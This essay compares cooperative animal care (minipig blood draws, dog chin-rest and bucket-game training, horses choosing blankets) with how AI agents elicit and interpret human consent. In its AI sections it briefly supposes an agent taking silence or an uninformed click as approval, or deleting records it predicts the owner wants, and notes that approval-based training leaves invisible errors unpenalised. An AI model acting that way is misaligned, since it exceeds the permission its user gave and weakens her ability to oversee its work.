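# What cooperative animal care suggests about how AI systems can read human preferences

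## Cooperative care, and people who cannot check what an AI does

Cooperative care is training that lets an animal take part in its own handling or treatment, and leave when it wants to. Zoos, marine parks, laboratories and veterinary clinics use it to take blood, give injections and examine animals without force. It is also an example of how someone who understands a procedure can find out what someone who doesn't understand it wants, and act on the answer. People who hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) systems are increasingly in the animal's position, because the system may understand the work better than they do.

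In a Danish laboratory, a young female minipig (a small breed of pig kept for research) followed a green rubber ball on a stick up a ramp and into a wagon. She put her snout on an IKEA bathroom shelf and stood there while a technician drew blood from her jugular vein. Nobody held her. She could have ended the session at any moment by taking her snout off the shelf and walking back to her pen. The trainer would have followed and given her a sip of apple juice there, the same juice she got for staying. Schiøler, Jensen and Sørensen (2025) designed the training this way so that a pig would lose nothing by leaving, and they report in *Blood Sampling in Göttingen Minipigs* that no pig ended a session early.

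Some weeks earlier, the same animals had gone through the standard procedure. A technician caught each pig, carried it to a V-bench (a cushioned trough that holds the animal on its back) and pressed a pen against its neck in place of a needle. All six pigs squealed as the technician caught and lifted them, and again on the bench. Their hearts beat 142 times a minute on average, compared with 102 in a soft sling that held them belly down. Since there was no needle, the pigs must have been protesting mainly at the catching, lifting and holding.

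None of the pigs squealed during training, but the results were more mixed than the scene in the wagon suggests. Two females gave blood. One male let the technician insert the needle three times, but the technician missed the vein each time. Another female fell off the ramp on day 14 and was afraid of it for several days. By the last day, the trainer could lead her only halfway into the wagon. The other two males ignored the apple juice because there were females in heat nearby, and they dropped out. Their dropping out is perhaps the best evidence in the study that a pig could decline. Schiøler and colleagues measured heart rate and the stress hormone cortisol only under restraint, so their case for training over restraint rests on how the pigs behaved. They took voluntary blood samples on only one day, so nobody knows how often the pigs would have come back.

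### From restraint to participation

For most of the history of zoo medicine, vets relied on restraint and sedation, and they still need both. *Clinical Care Programs for Zoo Animals* (Clancy, 2021) describes squeeze cages, long-handled nets for small mammals and birds, and chutes for hoofed animals in which the floor drops until the animal hangs in a V-shaped frame. *Clicker Training in Minipigs to Reduce Stress during Blood Collection* describes the conventional tool for minipigs, a loop of rubberised steel cable around the upper jaw. Vets use darts to anaesthetise animals that are too large or dangerous to hold, but anaesthesia has its own risks. Closely related species can react differently to the same drug. A frightened animal usually needs a higher dose, and may then be at greater risk of capture myopathy, which is muscle damage that follows overheating and a build-up of acid in the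 body. Restraining or sedating an animal for a routine blood test could therefore endanger it more than any illness the test might detect.

The alternative came from animal training. Fernandez and Martin (2022), in *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*, give much of the credit to Keller and Marian Breland, who showed that rewards could get many different species to take part in procedures willingly. Marine parks adopted the method early. By 1983 killer whales had been presenting their tail flukes for blood sampling for years, and that spring staff at Marineland in Los Angeles set out to teach dolphins and sea lions to do the same. The dolphins learned to lie level in the water beside a platform, where they could breathe and watch, and to keep their flukes still against it. The programme also covered passing a two-centimetre tube into the stomach. Sweeney (1984), in *Behavioral Techniques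 for Preventative Medicine in Marine Mammals*, concluded from how easily the training went that the animals had mostly been resisting the restraint, and much less the medicine. The squealing of the Danish minipigs at a harmless pen, some forty years later, suggests the same.

Zoos extended the method to land animals. Staff at Denver Zoo taught nyala and bongo, both African antelopes, to walk into crates for blood draws. Aquariums used it too, and *The Future of Husbandry Behaviors in a Zoological Setting* describes a manta ray that learned to swim into a stretcher. In their *Animal Training Guidelines* for European zoos, Heidenreich, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) call training an essential part of care and say that zoos used to consider it a luxury.

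In *A Review on Mitigating Fear and Aggression in Dogs and Cats*, Riemer, Heritier and colleagues (2021) trace cooperative care for dogs and cats back to zoos. As a practical reason for its appeal, they note that 28 percent of cat owners and 22 percent of dog owners said they would see the vet more often if the visit were less stressful for the animal. A dog may learn, for example, to step onto a mat when it is ready for handling, and the handler stops when it steps off. There are now textbooks and online courses for vets and owners. Laboratories now use cooperative care too. In *Assessing Physiological and Behavioral Stress Parameters in Trained Goats* (December 2025), each goat had on average eight sessions of 13 minutes to prepare it for repeated blood sampling.

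Cooperative care is popular, but the evidence that it works is limited. Fernandez and Martin call reward-based handling commonplace in zoos, yet found only a handful of publications that tested its effects. For pets, Riemer and colleagues cite a study in which owners trained their dogs at home for four weeks, using written and video instructions, and took them on additional friendly visits to the clinic. The dogs improved only slightly.

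### Two kinds of reinforcement

Cooperative care relies on positive reinforcement, making a behaviour more likely by adding something after it. When a minipig touched the green ball with its snout, the trainer clicked a small noisemaker and gave the pig apple juice. The pig came to touch the ball more readily. The click let the pig identify exactly which movement had earned the juice.

Negative reinforcement also makes a behaviour more likely, but by removing something. "Positive" and "negative" here mean adding and taking away, not kind and unkind. If a dog snaps at a vet and the vet backs off, the unpleasant handling stops, so the dog is more likely to snap at the next visit. Riemer and colleagues describe this pattern as one source of aggression at the clinic, though they don't use the technical term.

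An animal that stands still for juice can look much like one that stands still because that is the quickest way to make pressure stop. Gail Laule, a consultant to zoos and aquariums, argued for the first method, positive reinforcement, at a 2002 forum of the American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA). According to the AVMA's *Zoo animal welfare boosted by environmental enrichment, positive reinforcement training*, Laule said that this method lets animals cooperate voluntarily and also lets them refuse, then added that a trainer's job is to make it worth the animal's while to agree. The two remarks are slightly in tension, because a trainer who can always increase the reward is influencing the animal's choice as well as waiting for it.

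### Principals, agents and feedback

In economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, a person or party whose wishes the agent should serve. When a homeowner hires a builder, the homeowner is the principal and the builder is the agent. The principal often knows or understands less about the work than the agent does, and so cannot fully judge it. The homeowner can see that the lights come on but not whether the wiring behind the plaster is safe. This makes the homeowner a less capable principal, however capable they are in other respects. An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a person and carries out the steps itself, for example by editing files, running other programs or sending messages. Almost anyone who uses one can be in the homeowner's position, unable to fully judge the work done for them.

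AI systems have to learn what their principals want from somewhere. A language model, the kind of AI behind most chatbots and agents, starts by learning to predict text, and at that stage it has no reliable tendency to do as anyone asks. Developers then use learning from human feedback, which means training the system to produce what human judges rate highly. In a common version, a judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from a large number of these choices to give each answer a score, r. The developers fit the scores so that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

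1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a chance of about 73 percent. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers earn higher scores.

People give more signals once they use the system. They type instructions, and an agent may wait for their approval before a risky step or hand over finished work for them to accept or send back. Ratings, instructions and approvals all carry information about what somebody wants, but a rating or an approval can reflect only what the person noticed. If an answer contains an error that no judge can see, it scores as well as a correct answer, and the training does nothing to discourage the error.

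AI agents now write much of the code that people are asked to check. Programmers propose changes to a shared project through pull requests, which somebody should check before the change goes in. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 percent of all pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. That came to 110 million in one month. These changes still go through the ordinary review process, but the reviewer may also be an AI agent. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. About 47 percent said that their organisations relied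 on AI agents to review the code those same agents had written. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, so it had an interest in finding a shortage of reviewers. Even allowing for that, a great many people are approving work that they have not fully understood.

### The keeper and the AI

In this comparison, the keeper corresponds to the AI and the animal to the person, although the reverse may seem natural because developers train AI systems with something like rewards. It is the keeper who knows what the needle is for and what may happen if nobody takes the sample. The keeper also sets up the situation in which the animal responds, down to the height of the shelf and the choice of juice, and afterwards decides what the response meant. An AI agent that asks a user whether to go ahead with a database change is in much the same position, because it has picked the question,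 the moment and the wording, and it will interpret the reply.

The less knowledgeable party still has information the other lacks. A minipig cannot assess a drug trial, but it is the best available source on whether standing in a wagon with a needle in its neck is tolerable. A shop owner who cannot read code still knows what the shop's website is for.

The analogy between a keeper and an AI agent is only partial, because the keeper works for a zoo or laboratory, and the animal had no say in the institution's goals. Blood tests at a zoo are often for the animal's own health, while blood samples in a drug trial are for other people's. An AI agent should serve the person whose answer it is reading, so cooperative care cannot provide a model of a loyal agent. Its techniques may still be useful, because they developed among handlers who had their own reasons to want the animal to agree. Training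 an AI system on approvals creates a similar bias, since it strengthens whatever tends to get approved.

AI users differ from captive animals in other ways. A person can ask what a proposal means, object in words or bring in an expert. Novack, Schnell-Peskin and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Science and Social Validity of Companion Animal Welfare* that humans control every resource in a captive animal's life. Users and software do not have that relationship. No published work appears to connect the two fields directly, so any lesson drawn from one for the other is an inference, and it can fail because of facts about animals or about AI.

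Cooperative animal care and AI raise the same three questions: how to elicit a preference, how to respect it, and how to verify it. The minipigs needed a ramp, a shelf and three weeks of practice before standing still could count as an answer. The Danish laboratory respected the pigs' preferences by letting them walk away and still get their juice. It is hard to tell whether the two females who gave blood were content to be there or had just learned that putting their snouts on the shelf brought apple juice. When a programmer clicks "approve" on a change across a dozen files, it is equally hard to tell whether the programmer wanted that change or only wanted to get to the next one.

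## Consent, assent, dissent and acquiescence

When a minipig keeps her snout on the shelf while a technician draws her blood, observers might disagree about whether she has consented, is willing, or is only putting up with it. Ethicists have separate words for these, mostly borrowed from the rules for medical research on people, and the choice of word affects what the technician may do next.

Consent is intentionally giving someone permission, and so waiving a right, while understanding what one is permitting. A patient who agrees to an operation releases the surgeon from the duty not to cut her. Assent is behaviour that willingly affirms an interaction, with no intention to waive a right. A dog assents to a walk when it picks up its ball and goes to the gate. Dissent is behaviour that refuses an interaction, such as leaving, hiding or struggling. The minipigs that squealed on the V-bench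 were dissenting. Acquiescence is putting up with something without affirming or resisting it.

The first three definitions follow Pepper and Healey in *Interspecies Justice*, a philosophical argument that animals should have a say in how people treat them. *A New Strategy for Animal Research* (2023) instead reserves "assent" for individuals who have some understanding beforehand of what will happen to them. It gives the example of a study at Emory University in which dogs lay unrestrained in a brain scanner and could get out whenever they liked. The researchers counted a dog as assenting if it showed no signs of unwillingness, which is closer to acquiescence.

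### A bath, a frozen animal and a refused operation

A dog that stands in the bath and lets its owner wash it may be assenting or acquiescing. Pepper and Healey describe a dog that reluctantly accepts a bath because it would otherwise have to stay in the kitchen, and they call this assent. On their view, a dog can agree to a bath without enjoying it, as people do with the dentist, provided it knows what a bath involves and could have run away. A dog that didn't know what was coming, or couldn't get away, would only be acquiescing, though it might look the same. The example is awkward because Pepper and Healey also hold that assent doesn't count if someone obtains it by threatening violence or deprivation, and being shut out of the living room is a mild deprivation. They leave open how much pressure is too much.

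A rabbit that lies motionless on a vet's table is harder to read. *A New Strategy for Animal Research* notes that prey animals may freeze under stress, whereas a predator may become more aggressive. *What Would Miffy Do?*, an article on how people might give consent on an animal's behalf, counts staying still as a possible form of dissent when a procedure requires the animal to move. The rabbit may therefore be refusing, too frightened to refuse, or calm, and a vet can't tell which just from seeing that it isn't struggling. The minipig on the shelf was motionless too, but she had walked up the ramp and put her snout there herself, which is better evidence that she was willing.

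In the last case, a woman fears for her life and wants her doctor to perform the operation that the doctor says she needs, but she refuses permission for religious reasons. Because refusing is all that her religion requires of her, she may even hope that the doctor will overrule her, and everyone in the room may know it. Pepper and Healey say the doctor still may not operate. The woman wants the operation but has not consented to it, so wanting something must be different from permitting it, and a doctor who could read her wishes perfectly would still not have her permission.

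### The argument that assent can do the work of consent

Pepper and Healey begin with a puzzle. If animals have a right to decide some things for themselves but cannot consent, it seems that nobody may ever touch, hold or bathe them. Their way out of the puzzle has six steps:

1. An individual has a right to self-determination in a matter if it has a strong enough interest in controlling that part of its life and is competent to decide.
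2. Many animals meet both conditions in some matters.
3. Consent, which is how people usually let others do what would otherwise violate such a right, requires an intention to waive the right.
4. Most animals cannot form that intention, because they lack the concepts of a right and of permission.
5. Animals can still show by their behaviour that they affirm or refuse an interaction.
6. In matters where an animal has the right, its assent can therefore make an interaction permissible, and going ahead against its dissent violates the right.

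This right is strong. If a competent patient refuses life-saving surgery, the surgeon must accept her refusal and may not weigh it against the years of life she would gain. Likewise, others would wrong an adult by stopping her from base jumping or pursuing a romance, even if they were right that it would end badly.

Part of the case for extending this right to animals is practical. A pig usually knows better than its keeper whether it enjoys being brushed, and having its wishes overridden frustrates any animal. Pepper and Healey also make the more controversial claim that control over one's own life is good in itself. Their example is Esther, a 650-pound house pig who spends her mornings rooting in the garden and playing with her toys. Esther can choose whether anyone pets her, even though she will never choose a career. Much of what people value in their own freedom is the ability to make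 similarly small choices, such as what to have for dinner or whether to cuddle.

The philosopher Alasdair Cochrane denies that animals have this kind of interest, because they can't step back and reflect on their values and plans. Healey and Pepper reply in a later article, *Pets, Power and Legitimacy* (2025), with an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. An adult has a right to eat a third chocolate bar without interference, even though no life plan depends on it and she may well be wrong about whether it is good for her. They argue that the value of controlling one's own experience explains this right, and that animals have experiences and preferences too. The example shows that reflection can't fully explain the right, but it doesn't settle how much weight a pig's interest in control has. Arnason (2020), in *The Emergence and Development of Animal Research Ethics*, leaves open whether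 agency matters for its own sake in a creature that cannot reflect on its reasons.

To decide whether an animal is competent, Pepper and Healey borrow three conditions from the treatment of human patients. The individual must be able to understand and reason about the relevant information, it must be able to communicate a choice, and the choice must reflect its values. Competence depends on the decision, so a patient may be able to decide about a mild sedative but not about a complex course of treatment. A cat knows enough to choose between the snow and a warm room, and communicates its choice by coming in or staying out. Whether a cat has values is less clear. Pepper and Healey settle for "quasi-values", meaning the preferences and goals that make things good or bad for the animal.

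Pepper and Healey test this with the case of Hubert, a stray cat in a Canadian winter. When a man named Dan opens the door and calls him in, Hubert sometimes prefers to sit in the snow. Dan must then leave him there, despite the cars, raccoons and frostbite, because Hubert lives with those dangers every day and understands them. Then a deadly virus spreads among the local cats, and Hubert resists being caught for a vaccination. This time Dan may catch him anyway, because nobody can explain the virus to him. Hubert's resistance is still a reason against vaccinating him, but it is no longer decisive. Even in such cases, an animal's wishes can sometimes decide the outcome. If a cat is terrified of the vet and needs surgery only for a minor complaint, Pepper and Healey think it may be best, all things considered, to leave him alone.

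Even a competent animal's assent makes an interaction permissible only if given voluntarily and with sufficient understanding. The weightier the interests at stake, the stronger the evidence of this must be. Passive indifference may be enough evidence of assent to being stroked, but not of assent to being ridden, put to work or made to perform demanding tricks. Knowing the individual animal also helps. Karen, in another of their examples, knows that her dog Jay takes an open car door to mean a trip, whereas a stranger who watched Jay jump in would not know what he expected.

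By this standard, putting a needle in the jugular vein requires much more from the animal than standing still. The minipigs did do more, but after a single day of blood sampling they probably knew the wagon and the juice much better than the needle. Pepper and Healey would object to keeping the minipigs in a laboratory at all. They think this already fails to respect animals, so whether the animals can assent to what happens there is generally irrelevant.

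In their 2025 article, Healey and Pepper take a similar view of pets, who rarely choose their homes and have no meaningful way to leave, and conclude that there is a strong moral reason to abolish pet keeping. This conclusion is compatible with the example of Karen and Jay. Jay can tell Karen that he wants to go in the car, and she should pay attention to that, but his agreement to a car trip does nothing to justify her control over the rest of his life.

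### Missing concepts and missing information

The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks that animals do consent. Pepper and Healey report his view that a dog who responds eagerly to "Do you want to go for a walk?" has consented to the walk. If she finds that it is hot outside, sits down and refuses to move, she has withdrawn her consent. Some people who work with animals use the word in a similar way. *Toward an integrated ethical review process*, a framework for reviewing animal experiments, uses "consent" to refer to whether and how an animal could withdraw. According to *A New Strategy for Animal Research*, the research guidelines at Farm Sanctuary in New York treat voluntary participation and careful observation of body language as ways to establish consent.

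Pepper and Healey answer this with the example of a woman who wants an operation but refuses it. If consenting were only a matter of having and showing a desire, her doctor could go ahead. Rowlands could reply that a dog has nothing like a refusal on principle, so anyone who can see whether she wants to go for a walk has learned everything there is to learn. On the walk itself, then, the two views lead to the same behaviour, which is setting off if the dog is keen and turning back if she sits down.

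Consent and assent differ in what the owner may conclude from them. A person who consents gives up a complaint she would otherwise have had, but the dog has given up nothing, because she doesn't know she had a complaint. It seems better to call her eagerness assent, because an owner who thinks of it as consent may feel released from duties that still apply, such as checking whether the pavement is too hot for her paws.

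A more common explanation of why animals can't consent is that they lack information. The philosopher Tom Regan wrote that nobody can inform them in the relevant way, and Pepper and Healey find a similar view in Christine Korsgaard. They test it with the example of a dog choosing between a walk in the sun and a rest in her favourite shady spot. She has all the information that matters, so if information were the only thing missing, she could consent to the walk. In their view she can't, because she doesn't know that going along would give someone permission.

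Regan's explanation still holds for many medical procedures, where animals lack the information as well as the concepts. *Interdisciplinary Animal Research Ethics*, a review, says that animals cannot form the intention to waive a right, and that the language barrier keeps them from understanding why researchers want them to take part. It is useful to separate these obstacles because a lack of information is easy to remedy when someone can explain the procedure, but no explanation will give a dog the concept of permission. Pepper and Healey give the example of a patient who can't give valid consent because she hasn't yet heard what her operation involves. She still has the right to decide and only needs someone to explain the operation. They use the example to show that a lack of information does not make someone incompetent, and they say that animals too should get the relevant information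 whenever there is a way to convey it.

Arnason doubts that most animals can assent in the sense doctors use for children too young to consent, because that requires some understanding of what will happen during a procedure. He thinks even nonhuman primates lack this understanding, with the possible exception of great apes. Dissent requires no information, only a wish to get away from something painful or stressful, so he treats acquiescence, rather than assent, as its opposite.

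His disagreement with Pepper and Healey is partly about what counts as understanding. A dog that has had fifty baths knows very well what a bath is like, and Pepper and Healey rely on that kind of understanding when they say that Jay can assent to being brushed. Repeated practice can also teach an animal what a blood draw feels like, but not why anyone wants the blood, and no monkey knows what a vaccine trial is for.

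Dissent requires less than consent or assent. *A New Strategy for Animal Research* argues that rodents and zebrafish, the most commonly used laboratory animals, may be able to dissent even if they can neither consent nor assent. Observers can still misread these animals, since one that pulls away may be tired or hungry, or may dislike the researcher rather than the procedure.

### Two reasons to respect a preference

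Someone who rejects animal rights may still have reason to heed an animal's refusal. *Is There a Role for Assent or Dissent in Animal Research?* (Kantin and Wendler, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of reason for respecting research participants' preferences. Welfare-based reasons come from what a preference reveals about how the individual is faring. Faunalytics' *Should Protections for Research With Humans Who Cannot Consent Apply to Research*, a summary of an earlier article by Wendler, gives the example of children who are too young to consent but can indicate that a procedure hurts. Agency-based reasons come from the value of controlling one's own life, whether or not one makes good choices.

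Kantin and Wendler argue that welfare-based reasons apply to the dissent of every animal used in research, so researchers should always consider it and sometimes respect it. They think agency-based reasons apply at least to chimpanzees. These reasons give researchers further grounds to respect such animals' dissent, and mean they should also seek assent when they can. This view doesn't depend on a particular moral theory. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their outcomes, can treat control over one's life as an especially important part of welfare, while someone who believes in rights can treat it as a claim on others.

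In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended that behavioural research on chimpanzees, and research comparing their genes with those of other species, should use only "acquiescent animals". This is a lower standard than Kantin and Wendler's, because a chimpanzee can acquiesce without affirming anything.

The difference between welfare and agency as reasons to respect dissent matters most when someone else knows better. Suppose a vet could measure a chimpanzee's distress exactly. The chimpanzee's refusal would then add little to what the vet knew about its welfare, but it would still have the same interest in deciding for itself. *What Would Miffy Do?* mentions that chimpanzees might dissent to anaesthesia or painkillers. Concern for their welfare might then favour overriding them, while respect for their agency would count against it. *A New Strategy for Animal Research* considers overriding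 dissent, training animals so that it doesn't arise, and changing the research to suit them.

### When a person has the concept but not the information

These philosophers were writing about animals, and Pepper and Healey explicitly set aside the question of how their account of assent applies between humans. Anything their account suggests about people and AI is therefore an inference.

A dog may understand a walk without having any idea of permission, whereas a person dealing with a capable AI often understands permission but not what she is being asked to permit. Suppose a shop owner who can't read code has an AI agent looking after her website, and the agent asks her to approve "migrating the orders table to a new schema". She knows that the agent should wait for her permission, that she is free to refuse, and that she will have less right to complain afterwards if she agrees. But she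 doesn't know what the migration involves. She easily meets two of the three conditions for competence, because she can communicate a choice and has values for it to reflect, such as not losing any orders. She falls short on the third, understanding, perhaps only because nobody has explained the change to her.

If she clicks "approve" anyway, she intends to give permission but lacks the understanding that consent requires. Her click resembles assent if she trusts the agent and wants the site to improve, but it is closer to acquiescence if she clicks to get rid of the message. An agent that took ten minutes of silence as a yes would make the same mistake as a vet who assumes that a motionless rabbit is calm.

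The shop owner can also be in the same position as the woman who refuses surgery. The owner may badly want her old customer records gone, yet have told the agent to delete nothing until her accountant has looked at them. An agent that predicted her wishes perfectly would conclude that she wants the records deleted, but it still wouldn't have permission to delete them. A reward model trained on human choices has the same limit, because however accurately it learns what people prefer, preferring something does not amount to permitting it.

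Assent is arguably enough. People often delegate work they don't understand, as a homeowner does with an electrician, and an agent that insisted on full technical understanding every time would be useless to the people who need it most. Pepper and Healey hold that valid assent can do as much as consent to make an interaction permissible. Their rule about stakes also seems to apply well here. The agent may need little more than an owner who doesn't mind to correct a spelling mistake on the website, but it should have a clear and willing yes before it changes how the site stores payments.

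But Pepper and Healey offer assent as a solution for individuals who cannot consent. Research on humans uses it similarly, for children and others who lack the capacity to consent, often alongside a guardian's proxy consent. The shop owner has that capacity, like the patient in the doctor's office, so somebody owes her an explanation. If the agent settled for her willingness, it would be treating her as permanently unable to understand something that a few sentences might make clear. Her click may not even be valid assent, since Pepper and Healey require sufficient understanding for that too. For people who can consent, assent is less than they are owed, except perhaps when very little is at stake.

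The explanation doesn't have to teach the shop owner how databases work. A patient can consent to surgery without knowing how to perform it, as long as she knows its purpose, its risks and the alternatives. The shop owner might need to hear that customers won't be able to order for an hour tonight, and that the notes on orders from before 2020 will be permanently deleted. She can judge better than the agent whether that matters, because she knows whether she ever looks at the notes, but she must still rely on the agent's description being accurate. She could also let the agent make technical decisions by itself as long as it deletes nothing. That would be real consent if she understood how much authority she was giving it.

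Some changes will be hard to summarize this way, perhaps because even the agent can't predict their effects. The shop owner is then a little like Hubert with the vaccine. But Dan could override Hubert because there was no way to explain anything about the virus to him, whereas the agent can at least tell the owner that it doesn't know what will happen. She may refuse for that reason alone, without understanding the change, and if she does, the agent has no more permission than it had before it asked.

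## How animals are taught to signal yes and stop

A dog that stands still while someone opens its eye is as hard to read as the motionless rabbit on the vet's table. Trainers who use cooperative care therefore teach the dog a position, such as resting its chin on a hand, and the handler touches the dog only while it holds that position. When the dog lifts its chin, the handler stops. Taking up the position is the start button, and leaving it is the stop button. The dog can agree to handling, or refuse it without growling, snapping or struggling.

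### Training for eye drops

Owners often have to give eye drops at home several times a day, and the dog's head has to stay still each time. Böhm (2020), in *Effect of cooperative care training on dogs' behaviour during a veterinary examination*, describes training that takes a dog as far as letting a stranger lift its eyelid. Eye drops need only a little more of the same:

1. The owner says a short word, such as "yes", and a second or two later reaches for a treat. The dog comes to expect food when it hears the word, so the owner can use it as the minipigs' trainer used the click.
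2. The owner uses a treat to guide the dog's chin into an open palm, then repeats the movement without the treat. They say the word as the chin touches the hand. Over many repetitions they wait a little longer before saying it, until the dog rests its chin there for several seconds.
3. While the chin rests on one hand, the owner moves the other hand slightly in the air near the dog's head. The movements gradually get larger.
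4. The thumb of the supporting hand moves to just below the eye. The other hand approaches the eye, touches the skin beneath it, touches the eyelid and finally lifts it, at first for an instant and later for two seconds. The owner then does the same with the other eye.
5. The owner shows the dog a closed bottle, holds it near the eye, and works up to an open bottle and a single drop. This step is an addition to Böhm's protocol, which ends at the eyelid.
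6. Someone the dog doesn't know goes through the same steps from the beginning. Later the dog practises on a table.

At first the dog gets a treat for every small step, and later it gets one treat for several steps in a row. The owner follows a harder repetition with an easier one. The touch has to come before the food so the dog learns that a hand near its face predicts a treat. Riemer and colleagues warn that a dog whose body grows tenser with repetition may be getting more afraid, in which case the steps are too big. If the dog lifts its chin, keeps licking its lips or looks away, the owner takes the hand off and makes the next attempt easier.

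A dog that knows the exercise decides when each repetition begins. Once the chin rest has become a start button, CattleDog Publishing, which produces material on animal handling, advises owners to wait for the dog to offer it and never to ask for it. When the dog lifts its chin, the owner stops, rewards the dog for stopping, and continues only if it puts its chin back. Holding out a hand is already something of an invitation, so a towel left on a chair may be a better chin rest. CattleDog Publishing also suggests practising with something the dog enjoys, such as grooming, so that it learns what the two signals do before they are used for anything unpleasant.

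Painful procedures need much more rehearsal. According to Novack and colleagues, skilled trainers recommend at least 100 painless rehearsals for every painful experience. The rehearsals help keep the dog willing, but they also give it good reason to expect no pain when it offers its chin for the painful procedure.

Trainers teach the chin rest with positive reinforcement, but the stop signal also works by negative reinforcement, because lifting the chin removes an unwelcome hand. Böhm acknowledges this for the dogs in her study, who also missed a treat when they stopped. She kept the steps in her protocol small so that the dogs would stay mainly for the food and rarely need relief from being handled.

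### The bucket game and start buttons

In the bucket game, which the London trainer Chirag Patel devised, the dog signals with its eyes. The handler puts treats in a small container where the dog can see it. *The Bucket Game*, a post on a forum for Labrador owners, describes two stages. In the first, the dog earns a treat by looking at the container, and nobody touches the dog. In the second, the handler moves a hand to an ear or a paw while the dog keeps looking, then gives it a treat and takes the hand away. If the dog looks away, the handler stops. The post recommends sometimes giving the dog a treat for looking without handling it, so that it doesn't have to accept handling to get food.

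Patel uses the gaze because people respond to dogs too late. Patricia McConnell, an animal behaviourist, recounts his remark that people tend to listen only when a dog is "shouting", for example by growling, and miss the "whispering" of a head that turns away. Whole Dog Journal's *Cooperative Care for Dogs* lists four things that a dog can communicate in the game: that it is ready, needs a break, wants to stop, or wants the handler to slow down. But the dog has only two signals, looking and looking away, so the handler must work out the rest from what the dog does next. A dog that looks back after two seconds probably wanted a break, and one that walks off probably wants to stop.

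The trainers Eva Bertilsson and Emelie Johnson Vegh developed start and stop buttons as a more general idea, which they apply to many species, including people. In most training, the handler gives a cue and the animal responds. Novack and colleagues define a start button as the animal's cue for the handler to begin, and a stop button as its cue for the handler to end. Almost any behaviour the animal can easily perform can serve as a button. ILLIS's *Does your animal have control*, an article on an animal-training website, describes a horse called Quoquette that starts a session of hoof handling by lifting its hoof.

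CCPDT's *Start buttons*, which announces a course Bertilsson and Johnson Vegh taught for dog trainers, presents the buttons as a way to get information from the learner at every stage of training. A handler might notice that a dog takes longer each time to put its chin down. The dog hasn't refused, but the handler has good reason to make the next step easier.

By this definition the bucket game is one kind of start button. It is practical because a dog can look at a bucket while standing, sitting or lying on its side, and can look away faster than it can move its body. But a glance away is easy to misread, since the dog may have heard a noise in the next room. The bucket also holds food, so a hungry dog might stare at it whether or not it felt ready to have its nails clipped. A chin on a towel is less ambiguous, and the handler can both see and feel it lift, though it suits some procedures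 better than others. Food can still influence the dog's choice in both methods, because both reward the dog for signaling yes.

### What a usable signal needs

Two people watching the same dog should be able to agree on whether it has given the signal. They can easily see whether its chin is on the hand, but a dog may lick its lips because it is nervous or because it has just eaten. The owners in Böhm's study still learned to watch for lip licking, lowered tails and ears turned back, since a dog can hold its position while growing more uncomfortable.

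The stop signal also has to be easy for a frightened animal to give. Lifting the chin takes almost no effort and is close to what a dog would do anyway to get away. Responding to such a small movement can make a larger one unnecessary. Novack and colleagues explain that dogs often lick their lips or turn away in threatening situations, and that if this gets them more distance, they don't need to do anything more dangerous. If people ignore these signals, the dog may then snap or bite.

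Trainers differ on whether to reward an animal for refusing. The dogs in Böhm's study got no treat when they stepped off their mat, while CattleDog Publishing recommends that owners reward dogs for stepping off. The Danish minipigs got juice whether they agreed or refused. Rewarding both answers could in principle teach an animal to hop on and off for food, though the minipigs did not do this. If only yes earns food, a hungry dog may put up with handling that it would otherwise refuse.

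Finally, the animal has to keep signaling its assent throughout. A dog that puts its chin down agrees only to the next moment of handling, and if it lifts its chin, the handler stops and waits for a new offer. The shop owner who clicks "approve" on a database change gives permission once, before the work starts, and that permission covers everything the AI agent does until the work is finished. This is often convenient for her, but if she becomes uneasy halfway through, she has to find a way to interrupt the agent, while the dog only has to lift its chin. The dog's method has limits too, because no signal can undo an injection once the drug is in the body.

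### When the handler cannot accept a no

Some treatments have to go ahead whatever the animal wants. When the animal is unlikely to agree to the end and the handler can't stop, Riemer and colleagues advise against using the target that the animal knows as its signal. They recommend separately training animals, with rewards, to accept different kinds of restraint.

Suppose a dog has a serious eye infection and would lose its sight without drops. The owner waits for the dog to rest its chin, but the dog then pulls away, so the owner holds its head and puts the drops in. Resting its chin has led to being held, and lifting it didn't stop the owner. The dog may stop offering its chin, even for things it used to enjoy. It may also stop lifting its chin to make people stop, and go back to struggling, which sometimes works. Behaviour analysts use the term extinction for the fading of a behaviour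 that no longer produces its usual result.

Keeping the signal out of forced treatments also helps the animal predict what is coming. Jønholt, Bundgaard and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Case Study on the Behavioural Effect of Positive Reinforcement Training* that if a trainer always gives a particular cue before an injection, a pig can learn that no cue means no needle and relax the rest of the time. Similarly, a dog whose owner never forces anything on it at the towel can learn that the towel is safe. Jønholt and colleagues add that a trainer who offers a choice must accept the animal's decision not to take part.

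The owner therefore has to decide before starting whether she could accept a no. If she couldn't, she might treat the dog in another room, without the towel, using a gentle hold that it has practised. In *Getting Consent at the Vet*, the veterinary technician Jessica Benoit recommends planning for emergencies. She suggests that the owner and the clinic agree in advance on which kind of restraint the animal tolerates best and from whom, which drugs might help, and whether the owner should stay during sedation. One reason she gives is that a plan can protect the animal's existing training.

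### Horses that choose their own blankets

An animal can use a chin rest to tell a handler whether to carry on, but not what it would prefer instead. In *Horses can learn to use symbols to communicate their preferences*, Mejdell, Buvik and colleagues (2016) taught horses to express such a preference, about wearing a blanket, by touching one of three symbols on boards. The symbols meant "blanket on", "blanket off" and "no change".

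The training had ten steps and took 10 to 15 minutes a day. The trainers first rewarded the horses for approaching and touching a board, then taught them what each symbol led to. The trainers also made the horses warm or cold, both to help them learn and to check that they understood. At certain stages, a horse needed 8 to 14 correct answers in a row to move on.

The horses reached the free-choice stage on day 11 on average, after roughly two to three hours of total training. A horse wearing a blanket could then choose between "blanket off" and "no change", and a horse without one could choose between "blanket on" and "no change". All 23 horses learned the task by day 14, the limit the researchers had set. Warmbloods, which are lighter riding horses, needed fewer days than the heavier coldbloods.

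Mejdell and colleagues then offered the horses the choice in different weather. The horses chose to stay without a blanket in nice weather and to have one on when it was wet, windy and cold. The link between weather and choice was statistically significant (χ² = 36.67, P < 0.005).

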